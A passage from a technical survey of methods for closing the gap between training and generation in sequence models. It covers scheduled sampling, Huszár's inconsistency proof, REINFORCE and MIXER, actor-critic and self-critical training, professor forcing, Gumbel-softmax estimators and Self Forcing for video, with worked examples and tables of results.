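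They thought the always-sampling model had learned to ignore its earlier predictions and use only the audio. It improved on the baseline by 10.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the best schedule. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from relying less on the prefix, which doesn't require an ability to recover from errors.

### "I took a long walk"

Ranzato and colleagues, whose own method, MIXER, scores whole sequences, objected that scheduled sampling takes each target word from the same position in the data, whatever the model has written so far. Suppose the true text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word in the data is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk", even though a full stop would be a better continuation. They added that the effect on the text a trained model generates was not well understood.

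Lamb and colleagues similarly noted that after a model generates several tokens in a row, it is unclear whether the true sequence still supplies the right target. Keeping these runs short reduces the problem, as does the gradual schedule. They also noted that scheduled sampling cannot train a model to continue beyond the length of its training sequences, because there are no targets there.

### Huszár's proof for two symbols

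Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, showed that these targets can make scheduled sampling learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This makes scheduled sampling inconsistent, unlike teacher forcing, which recovers the true distribution under those conditions.

The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model distribution $Q$ is from the true distribution $P$:

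$$KL[P\|Q]=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is the number of bits by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and it is zero only if $Q=P$.

Take sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model always predicts the first symbol under normal conditions. For the second, there are two cases. With probability $\epsilon$ the prefix is the true first symbol, and the target follows the correct distribution $P(x_2\mid x_1)$. Otherwise the prefix is a symbol $z$ that the model sampled, while the target comes from a data sequence whose real first symbol the model never receives. Such a target has no connection with $z$. It is distributed according to $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of second symbols in the data. The full objective is therefore

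$$KL\big[P(x_1)\,\big\|\,Q(x_1)\big]+\sum_z\Big(\epsilon\,P(z)\,KL\big[P(x_2\mid z)\,\big\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big]+(1-\epsilon)\,Q(z)\,KL\big[P(x_2)\,\big\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big]\Big)$$

where $P(z)$ is the true probability that $z$ comes first and $Q(z)$ is the model's. The two terms inside the sum pull the same prediction toward different answers. If the model has learned the first symbol correctly, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the appearances of any prefix $z$ come with correct targets and the rest with unconnected ones, so the best prediction is a mixture:

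$$Q(x_2\mid z)=\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

In the two-token language, *c* always follows *a* and never follows *b*, and half of all second tokens are *c*. The learned probability of *c* is therefore $\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\times0.5$ after *a* and $(1-\epsilon)\times0.5$ after *b*.

| | $\epsilon=1$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ | $\epsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of *c* after *a* | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
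| Probability of *c* after *b* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Loss on text from the data, in bits | 1.50 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| Generated texts that the language does not allow | 0% | 25% | 50% |

At $\epsilon=0$ the model ignores its prefix, and half of the sequences it generates are impossible. Huszár argued that in longer sequences the method pushes a model to memorize which symbols are common at each position, so its hidden state only needs to count positions.

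Scheduled sampling fails in this example because its targets don't fit the model's own prefixes. With labels that did fit, the stop-gradient version settled on the true distribution. Restoring the consequence term would not fix scheduled sampling here. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the expected later loss is 1.71 bits whether the model samples *a* or *b*, so it does not favor either token, even though *a* is easier to continue.

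O'Neill and Bollegala (2021), in *k-Neighbor Based Curriculum Sampling for Sequence Prediction*, tried to avoid the problem by replacing true tokens with words of similar meaning rather than with the model's own predictions. They argued that the objective then has a unique optimum, because the replacements no longer depend on the model. But that optimum can still be wrong, because if *b* sometimes replaces *a* in the prefix while the target remains *c*, the model still learns to expect *c* after *b*.

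### Why an inconsistent method won a competition

Bengio and colleagues used scheduled sampling in the system that came first in the 2015 MSCOCO image captioning challenge. To explain this result, Huszár speculated that training stopped before it converged, and that the interaction of early stopping, random restarts, the network's structure and the schedule for $\epsilon$ happened to produce a better model than teacher forcing did.

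Lamb and colleagues accepted Huszár's proof but replied that scheduled sampling had clearly made generated sequences more robust in experiments, which suggested that something in teacher forcing did need fixing. This is compatible with the proof, since consistency concerns unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution. A small network with limited data might gain more from training on its own prefixes than it loses from some wrong targets.

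The always-sampling results give mixed support to the proof. In speech, the model stopped using its prefix, as Huszár's analysis predicts, and this did little harm because the audio identifies most of the labels. An image doesn't determine the wording of its caption, so ignoring the prefix should ruin captions, and the score did collapse to 11.2. The parsing results fit the proof less well. A sentence nearly always determines its parse tree, so an ideal model could write the tree without looking at its prefix, yet always sampling often produced invalid trees. Bengio and colleagues explained the caption results by saying that a model has a hard time learning the task when it trains only on its own output, and this seems to explain the parsing results better.

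### The two directions of KL divergence

Huszár also doubted that the prefixes were the real cause of poor samples. Maximum likelihood minimizes $KL[P\|Q]$, which averages over real texts. It heavily penalizes a model for giving any of them a very low probability, but penalizes it much less for producing bad text. A model too simple to represent the true distribution therefore spreads its probability widely enough to cover all the real texts, and also generates texts that never occur.

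A person judging samples does something closer to the reverse. If a sample looks odder the less probable it is in reality, the judge's average surprise is $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\log P(x)$. A model could minimize this by always producing the single most likely text, so Huszár added a reward for variety, which gives $KL[Q\|P]$.

Suppose that a model of the two-token language cannot use its prefix. Minimizing $KL[P\|Q]$ gives the last column of the table above, where every real text is possible but half of the output is wrong. Minimizing $KL[Q\|P]$ gives a model that either always writes *ac* or always writes *b* followed by *d* or *e*. Both solutions have a divergence of one bit, and in each the output is always correct but half of the language is missing. If the model can represent $P$, minimizing either divergence gives $Q=P$.

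$KL[Q\|P]$ averages over the model's own text, so its gradient includes a consequence term. But it is impractical as a training objective because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, and the data contain only examples. Huszár proposed approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real samples from generated ones.

### Transformers and present use

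Scheduled sampling added almost no computation to training a recurrent network, but it prevents a transformer from training on all positions in parallel. *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) avoids this by using two passes. The model first predicts every token in parallel from the true prefixes, then trains on a mixture of the true tokens and these predictions.

In their translation tests from German to English, the baseline scored 29.62 BLEU. Inserting the most likely word lowered this to 20.57, while inserting a weighted average of several candidate words gave between 29.25 and 29.58. From Japanese, the averages improved on the baseline of 19.46 by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Backpropagating through the averages, as differentiable versions of the method do, made the results worse for both language pairs.

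After one pass, each inserted token has still been predicted from a true prefix. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues repeated the sampling and mixing, so that later passes continue text that already contains the model's own tokens. They proved that if there are as many passes as tokens and no true tokens are mixed in, the result has the same distribution as ordinary generation. In practice a single pass was enough, and it ran at 35 training steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 0.13 for original scheduled sampling.

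The gains depended on the task. Image quality improved, with a distance score (lower is better) falling from 52.4 to 41.5. In dialogue, Duckworth and colleagues claimed a gain of 1.6 BLEU, but the largest difference between the averages they report is 0.6. A small model's summaries improved, while a larger model's summaries got slightly worse with its best decoding method. Translation did not benefit (28.57 against 28.74), possibly because its outputs are short.

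Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation*, still described scheduled sampling as widely used in translation. Their version inserts more of the model's tokens at later positions, where errors have had time to accumulate. Scheduled sampling did not spread to large language models, and *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) attributes this to its poor scaling. Researchers still try it in fine-tuning, often as a baseline. *Predicting Through Generation* (2025) reports that on arithmetic problems, a transition over 1,000 steps worked best, while 100 steps made predictions unstable and 7,000 left the model too dependent on true tokens. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) says that scheduled sampling has improved on teacher forcing "only marginally and occasionally", and finds it weaker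 on four datasets than a method that blends each true token with the model's prediction.

The method has lasted better in simulations of physical systems, where the recorded next state is usually a reasonable target even when the model's input is a slightly wrong prediction. *SMORE* (2026) uses it for equations that describe change over time. In *A graph neural network surrogate model for mesh-based crashworthiness prediction* (2025), it reduced the build-up of errors in simulated car crashes, though training entirely on the model's own predictions worked even better. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) raises the chance of inserting a prediction from 0 to 0.5 over the first eight epochs. It applies a stop-gradient to the inserted prediction and uses the true next state as the target, as in the 2015 method.

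## Reinforcement learning on whole sequences, 2015 to 2021

Scheduled sampling needs a target word for every prefix, but the data rarely contain a suitable one once the model's output differs from the true text. Scoring only the finished text avoids this problem. Ranzato and colleagues took this approach in 2015, in the paper that introduced the term "exposure bias".

Researchers also wanted to fix a mismatch between training and evaluation. They trained models on the cross-entropy of single words but judged them by scores for whole texts, usually BLEU for translations and captions and often ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the summary. Such scores depend only on which words the model outputs, so they provide no gradient for backpropagation.

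Ranzato and colleagues therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Each word is an action, and the reward, given after the last word, is the text's BLEU or ROUGE-2 score.

### REINFORCE

The gradient of a loss on sampled text had a direct term and a consequence term. A BLEU score contains no parameters once the words are fixed, so here the direct term is zero and the consequence term is the whole training signal. With $r(x)$ for the reward of text $x$, the gradient is

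$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

and training moves the parameters along it instead of against it, since a reward should go up. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams (the co-author of the 1989 article on teacher forcing) published in 1992, estimates this average from texts that the model samples.

In practice the update looks much like teacher forcing. Before a model computes probabilities, it computes a raw score for every word in the vocabulary. The gradients of the two losses with respect to these raw scores are

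$$\text{teacher forcing: } p_t-\mathbf 1(x^*_t)\qquad\qquad\text{REINFORCE: } (r-b)\big(p_t-\mathbf 1(x_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of next-word probabilities, $x^*_t$ is the word in the data, $x_t$ is the word the model sampled, and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is a list with a 1 at that word and 0 everywhere else. Each sampled word acts as its own target, weighted by the reward minus a baseline $b$. Training makes all the words in a text more likely if the text scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below. No target comes from a fixed position in the data, so the "walk walk" problem does not arise.

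### The baseline and variance

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the sampled word. Earlier losses dropped out of the consequence term for the same reason. Subtracting a baseline can reduce the variance, which is how widely single-sample estimates scatter around their average.

Suppose that in the two-token language every text starting with *a* earns a reward of 10 and every text starting with *b* earns 9. The model chooses *a* with probability 0.5, and training adjusts the log-odds of *a*. Without a baseline, a sample of *a* gives an update of +5 and a sample of *b* gives −4.5. The average of +0.25 is correct, but half of the samples give a large update in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 9.5, both samples give exactly +0.25.

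All the words of a text share one reward, so training makes a good word in a bad sentence less likely, and only averaging over many samples can correct this. Ranzato and colleagues predicted a separate baseline for each position from the model's hidden state.

### MIXER

REINFORCE also needs to start from a fairly good model. Ranzato and colleagues never got it to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an untrained model picks almost at random, so its sentences rarely earn a reward worth reinforcing. A trained model in the same experiments was in effect choosing among about 50 words.

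Their own method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from teacher forcing and moves away from it gradually. For translation, with texts of up to 25 words, the schedule was:

1. Train with teacher forcing and cross-entropy for 25 epochs.
2. For 5 epochs, keep this for all but the last three words of each text. The model samples those three itself and trains on them with REINFORCE.
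3. Extend REINFORCE to the last six words for another 5 epochs, then to the last nine, and so on until it covers the whole text.

For summaries and captions they used 20 epochs of cross-entropy and extended REINFORCE by two words at a time.

### End-to-End BackProp

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" also compares MIXER with a differentiable alternative it introduces, End-to-End BackProp. At each position, this method takes the $k$ most probable words, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and feeds the weighted mix forward as the next input. The mix changes smoothly with the parameters, so backpropagation can pass through it and adjust the probabilities of earlier words to reduce later losses. But the method keeps the cross-entropy loss, and, as in scheduled sampling, the target at each position is still the word at that position in the data.

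In these results, the models always chose the most likely next word (greedy decoding). The "Data as Demonstrator" column shows the results for scheduled sampling, which Ranzato and colleagues call by that name.

| | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | End-to-End BackProp | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
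| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

End-to-End BackProp never clearly improved on cross-entropy, so letting gradients flow back to earlier choices is not enough to help. Its target words can be wrong for the prefix, and it trains the model on blends of several words, which the model never receives as input when generating text.

MIXER's gains are harder to attribute, because it changes the prefixes, the credit for earlier choices and the measure being optimized at once. In translation, Data as Demonstrator gained 2.4 points to MIXER's 3.0 without any term for the consequences of earlier choices. In summarization, Data as Demonstrator did worse than cross-entropy, and MIXER's results depended on the choice of reward. Training MIXER on BLEU raised the ROUGE-2 score to 15.1, achieving about two thirds of the gain from training on ROUGE-2 directly. But training on ROUGE-2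 lowered the BLEU score of summaries from 8.16 with cross-entropy to 5.80.

The translation baseline was also weak. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) reported 19.33 for cross-entropy on the same data and 20.92 for REINFORCE without MIXER's schedule, which is about half of MIXER's gain. The gain disappeared with beam search, which keeps several of the most promising partial texts at every step. Cross-entropy then scored 21.46 and REINFORCE 21.35.

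### A reward in the two-token language

When the consequence term fully controls training, the reward determines whether the model drifts towards whatever is easy to continue.

Let the reward be the base-2 logarithm of a text's probability in the data. This is −1 for *ac* and −2 for *bd* or *be*. If the model has learned the second step and starts with *a* with probability $p$, its expected reward is

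$$-p-2(1-p)=p-2$$

which keeps rising until $p=1$. The model ends up writing *ac* every time. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that plain reward maximization inevitably leads to it.

Now add Huszár's reward for variety, which is the entropy of the model's texts (the average of $-\log_2 Q(x)$). The objective becomes his reverse divergence with the sign flipped:

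$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log_2P(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log_2Q(x)]=-KL[Q\|P]$$

Its optimum is $Q=P$, and the numbers show how the drift cancels. The entropy is $H(p)$ for the first token, where $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, plus one bit for the choice between *d* and *e* whenever the model starts with *b*. The total is

$$(p-2)+H(p)+(1-p)=H(p)-1$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$. Starting with *b* still costs one bit of reward, but it now earns one bit of entropy as well. The consequence term is fully present and the model learns the true distribution, so an open path need not distort what is learned.

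This works only if the first token also gets credit for the entropy that comes later. If each token gets credit only for the entropy at its own position, the $(1-p)$ drops out and the optimum moves to $p=2/3$. The size of the bonus matters too. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the general formula for a reward $R$ with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a starting distribution $p_0$:

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,p_0(x)\exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

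where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An entropy bonus is the case where $p_0$ gives every text the same probability. At $\beta=1$ the two-token model recovers $p=0.5$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it chooses *a* with probability 0.998. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same limit for models that choose among problem-solving strategies: if the best strategy's lead in reward is large compared with $\beta$, nearly all the probability still goes to it.

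In practice, the rewards of this period scored generated text against references. Under such a reward, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring translation of a source sentence every time. That suits a translation system, which has to deliver one good answer, better than it suits a general language model.

### Less noisy versions

Most of the work that followed tried to get a better gradient from the same kind of reward.

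Bahdanau and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final score that each possible next word would lead to. The critic receives the reference translation as an input, which is possible because the critic is used only in training. The translation model (the actor) then shifts probability towards words with high predicted scores, and at each position it learns about the whole vocabulary instead of one sampled word. This lowers the variance of the gradient estimate, but the critic's errors bias the estimate. Actor-critic training scored 21.66, compared with 20.92 for REINFORCE and 22.24 for REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline.

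Some of this gain may have come from reduced overfitting, since the methods that trained on generated text fitted the training set less closely. Bahdanau and colleagues checked this on a spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data. With half of the characters corrupted, actor-critic training cut the character error rate from 38.12% to 35.89% on strings of 10 characters, and from 40.87% to 37.0% on strings of 30. Overfitting cannot explain these improvements, and the gain was larger on longer strings, as expected if errors accumulate. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) added an entropy bonus to actor-critic training but still had to pretrain the model with maximum likelihood.

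Minimum risk training compares many translations of the same sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations per sentence, added the reference, rescaled the probabilities within this set and minimized the expected loss over it. On Chinese-to-English translation, this raised BLEU by up to 7.20 points over maximum likelihood training. Two people compared 100 pairs without knowing which system had produced which translation. Each preferred the minimum risk version in just over half of the pairs and the maximum likelihood version in about a quarter.

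Self-critical training uses the score of the model's own greedy output as the baseline, so a sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the caption the model would normally give. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used it to raise the best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. Their models had already trained on some of their own words through scheduled sampling before self-critical training began. They also found that captioning models did not need MIXER's gradual schedule after cross-entropy training. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, described the method as the new standard for captioning. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still uses a version whose baseline is the average reward of several captions.

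### A constant reward that worked as well

Self-critical training also made captioning models assign much higher probabilities to the words in their top captions. For a photograph of a boat in an odd place, the typical probability per word was about 0.29 after cross-entropy training and 0.82 after self-critical training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that much of what reinforcement learning achieved in translation was a similar concentration of probability on fewer words, which they called the peakiness effect.

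Choshen et al. (2020) trained a German-English transformer with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

Training with a constant reward makes likely words even more likely, even though the average gradient is zero. Suppose that a model chooses between two words and gives one of them a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten it samples that word and the update raises the word's log-odds by 0.1, while one time in ten it samples the other word and the log-odds fall by 0.9. Training samples only a few words for any given prefix, so most prefixes get only the small increases.

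Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The best word had a reward of 2, the ten words that were initially most likely had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0. REINFORCE made the best word the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the real model, when the reference word was not already the first choice, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time. Although REINFORCE in principle gives every word credit for its consequences, in practice it cannot do so for a word that the model almost never samples.

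They also objected that minimum risk training rescales probabilities within a sample, which changes the objective. In their three-outcome example, the expected reward is highest when a parameter equals 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295.

### The replies

Other evidence on translation was mixed. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that reinforcement learning is unstable but reported the best result so far on a Chinese-English benchmark. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that strong systems were hard to improve this way, and cited a case from 2016 in which BLEU rose but human judges saw no improvement.

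Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) responded directly to Choshen and colleagues in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When they applied reinforcement learning to data a model had already trained on, they also found little improvement, at most about half a BLEU point. They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and adapted it to transcribed talks, using only BLEU scores as feedback.

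| German-English, adapted to talks | BLEU (beam search) |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward, average reward as baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the model's probabilities more than any other method in the comparison but produced no improvement, so peakiness alone cannot explain the improvements from other rewards. The baseline added almost two points here, whereas in Choshen and colleagues' experiments, centering the reward on zero stopped the model from learning at all. The two sets of results are compatible if the reward matters mainly when it gives the model new information. The large gains also required references, since BLEU is computed with them, and training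 on those references directly still worked better.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling unlikely words more often moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, so the ranking is not as fixed as the simulations suggested. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, traced much of the difficulty to the size of the vocabulary. They started from a final layer that generalizes across similar words, so that a reward for one word also affects its near-synonyms. This improved the results of reinforcement learning by an average of 1.5 BLEU points.

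These methods still needed teacher forcing at the start of training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer expected every method they tested to fail if trained from scratch, because a randomly initialized model would never sample a translation that earned any reward.

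## Professor forcing and differentiable samples, from 2016

REINFORCE learns from one number per text, so it needs many samples. Backpropagation gives much more detailed feedback, but it can't pass through a sampled token. From 2016, researchers tried two ways to avoid this problem. One kept the sampled tokens and trained the hidden states the model computes while it generates. The other replaced the sampled token with something smooth enough for backpropagation to pass through.

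### Professor forcing

Lamb and colleagues noticed that a network's hidden states drift when it generates. After 500 steps of generated audio, a teacher-forced model's states lay in a different region from its states on real recordings. Their method, professor forcing, trains the network to remove this difference. The network runs once on true text and once in free-running mode, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which run produced the hidden states.

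Write $B_\theta(y)$ for the hidden states that the network computes when the text $y$ fills its prefixes. (The next-token probabilities can be included too.) Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that these states came from the teacher-forced run. The discriminator minimizes an ordinary classification loss:

$$C_d=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[-\log D(B_\theta(y))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[-\log(1-D(B_\theta(y)))\big]$$

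The generating network has three losses of its own:

- $\text{NLL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[-\log p_\theta(y)]$ is the usual teacher-forcing loss.
- $C_f=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[-\log D(B_\theta(y))]$ is low when the discriminator classifies free-running states as teacher-forced.
- $C_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[-\log(1-D(B_\theta(y)))]$ is low when it classifies teacher-forced states as free-running. This loss is optional.

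A poor discriminator gives misleading gradients, so Lamb and colleagues passed its gradient to the generating network only when its accuracy was above 75%. They stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy was above 99%, because further training made the results worse.

### Where the gradient goes

The parameters affect $C_f$ in two ways, as they did in the loss on sampled text:

$$\nabla C_f=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\big(-\log D(B_\theta(y))\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log D(B_\theta(y))\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

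The first term holds the sampled text fixed and trains the hidden states, including those at earlier steps, along the hidden-state path. The second is the consequence term, for which Lamb and colleagues describe no estimator. They consider it a practical advantage that their method works on discrete data without approximating backpropagation through the samples.

Professor forcing can still change a token's probability, because the model computes its probabilities from the same hidden states. But the training doesn't account for how choosing that token affects what follows.

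Suppose a model of the two-token language starts with *a* 70% of the time instead of 50%. A hidden state that follows *a* then comes from the teacher-forced run with probability 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42, and a state that follows *b* with probability 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. With a discriminator that has learned these values, $C_f$ is 1.26 bits after *a* and 0.68 bits after *b*. The consequence term would correctly make *a* less likely. The direct term can only alter the states themselves, for example by making the state after *a* more like the state after *b*. The teacher-forcing loss has to prevent this, because the two states should lead to different predictions.

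The discriminator's accuracy in this example is also only 60%, so its gradient would never reach the model. Longer texts give the discriminator more evidence, which may be one reason Lamb and colleagues found no benefit for speech synthesis when the training sequences had fewer than 100 steps.

The handwriting model is a special case because it outputs continuous pen coordinates, along with a yes-or-no signal for lifting the pen. A gradient could pass through the sampled coordinates without approximation, but Lamb and colleagues do not say whether they allowed this.

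### Results of professor forcing

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, professor forcing lowered the validation loss of a character-level model from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character but made training take three times as long. It made no difference at word level. Lamb and colleagues suggested that long-range dependencies matter more when the model works character by character.

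The improvements were clearer in long samples. For handwriting, the training sequences had only 50 steps, enough for a few letters, and the models generated 1,000 steps. Forty-eight volunteers each compared 16 pairs of samples, and they preferred professor forcing in 590 of 768 comparisons (76.8%). For audio, the training data were three hours of monks chanting, cut into sequences of 4,000 steps. Twenty-nine volunteers rated samples from 1 to 3. Professor forcing averaged 2.20 and teacher forcing 1.30.

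The handwriting comparison favors professor forcing because that model generated 1,000 steps at a time during training, while the teacher-forced model never went beyond 50. The result is good evidence that training at the full length helps, but it doesn't show how much the discriminator's method of comparing hidden states contributed.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

To give a token credit for its consequences through backpropagation, the draw itself has to be differentiable. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, started from an exact way of sampling. For each token $i$, draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and pick the token with the largest $\log p_i+g_i$. This picks each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. All the randomness is in $u_i$, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so picking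 the largest value is the only step that blocks the gradient. They replaced that step with a smooth one:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The model's next step receives a blend of all the tokens, weighted by $y_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single token. If *a* and *b* are equally likely and their noise values are 1.0 and 0.2, the weight on *a* is 0.69 at $\tau=1$ and 0.9997 at $\tau=0.1$.

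A high temperature gives steady gradients, but they are biased because they are computed for blends of tokens that the model never receives when it generates text. At a low temperature the blends are nearly real tokens, but the gradients have high variance, since most draws give almost no gradient and the few near-ties give a very large one. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, but kept it above zero.

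### The straight-through estimator

An older method, the straight-through estimator, passes the sampled token forward but computes the gradient as if the model had passed on its probabilities. Later steps therefore receive only real tokens, but the gradient is for a different calculation from the one that produced the loss. Jang and colleagues trace the method to a 2013 article by Yoshua Bengio and others.

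The two-token language shows the resulting bias. Let $z$ be the weight on *b* in the input to the second step, so that $z=0$ means *a* and $z=1$ means *b*. The later loss is 0 after *a* and 1 after *b*, so raising the probability $p$ of *a* changes the expected later loss at a rate of $-1$. If the network's loss at intermediate values is $z$, the straight-through estimate is also $-1$. If it is $z^2$, the losses for the two real tokens are unchanged, but the slope is 0 at *a* and 2 at *b*. With $p=0.9$, the average estimate is then $-0.2$ instead of $-1$. The estimate depends on how the network responds to blends of tokens, which never occur in real text.

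Jang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using a real token in the forward pass and the gradient of the Gumbel-softmax blend in the backward pass. They tested the estimators on small images of handwritten digits. One task was to complete the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and the other was to model whole digits through a compressed code.

| | Bias and variance | Loss, completing digits | Loss, modeling digits |
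|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | no bias, high variance | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| Straight-through | biased, and the mismatch can add variance | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-softmax | biased at high temperature, high variance at low temperature | 59.0 | 101.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | biased, but feeds real choices forward | 59.7 | 107.8 |

Accepting some bias to reduce variance worked well here, but these networks made only a few dozen choices among ten options each. A language model may make hundreds of choices in a row, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

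### Differentiable scheduled sampling

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017) applied these blends to text in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*. In their example, the reference translation is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling makes "purrs" more likely after "dog", but no gradient reaches the earlier mistake of choosing "dog".

Their first version feeds forward a blend dominated by the most likely word, so the loss at the third word can also make "cat" more likely at the second. A second version adds Gumbel noise to imitate sampling. Both are biased because a blend only approximates the chosen word, and the noise in the second also adds random variation.

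On recognizing names in German text, teacher forcing had an F1 score of 53.32, the better form of scheduled sampling 54.83 and the best differentiable version 56.33. Their BLEU scores on German-English translation were 19.11, 19.85 and 20.60. Across both tasks, the differentiable versions beat the matching form of scheduled sampling in six of eight comparisons, tied one and lost one. Ranzato and colleagues' End-to-End BackProp had used similar blends without success, so the details seem to matter. Goyal and colleagues found that results improved when they mixed in true tokens and gradually reduced them, and that training for translation was unstable without any.

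The targets still come from fixed positions in the data, so the inconsistency of scheduled sampling remains. The new gradient has the same problem, because it penalizes "dog" for making the reference's next word harder to predict, even if "The dog barks" is a good sentence.

### Self Forcing in video

Video generators avoid the discrete draw. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into images through denoising steps. Each step is a smooth function of the noise and the parameters, so backpropagation can pass through a generated frame without a relaxation. Many recent systems generate a video in chunks of a few frames, each conditioned on the earlier chunks, so they have the same gap between training and use as a language model. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) points out that, as with text, the data contain no correct continuation of the model's own output.

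Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, replaced the recorded frame with a judgment of the whole video. Their method starts from a pretrained model and continues as follows:

1. Generate a complete video chunk by chunk, using the model's own earlier chunks as context. Each chunk takes at most four denoising steps, and a random draw decides at which step to stop.
2. Keep the gradient only for the last denoising step of each chunk.
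3. Store each finished chunk in the cache of internal numbers that later chunks read through attention. Block the gradient at this cache.
4. Compare the generated videos with real ones and change the parameters to make the two distributions more alike.

The main version of step 4 minimizes $KL[Q\|P]$, which Huszár had considered impractical to train on directly. A large frozen video model now stands in for the true distribution $P$. For any video, it estimates the direction of change that would make the video more probable. A smaller network estimates the same direction for the generator's output, and the difference between the two estimates gives the gradient for each frame.

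On VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality, the model scored 84.31, compared with 84.26 for the slower model it was built from. It produced 17 frames per second on a single graphics processor, up from 0.78 for the slower model, and the delay before the first frame fell from 103 seconds to 0.69. Training took about 1.5 hours on 64 processors. NVIDIA's *Self-Forcing* documentation includes instructions for running the model with about 24 GB of graphics memory.

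A controlled comparison isolates the training method more clearly:

| VBench total score | Three-frame chunks | Single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, ordinary denoising loss | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Teacher forcing, distribution matching | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Self Forcing, distribution matching | 84.31 | 84.26 |

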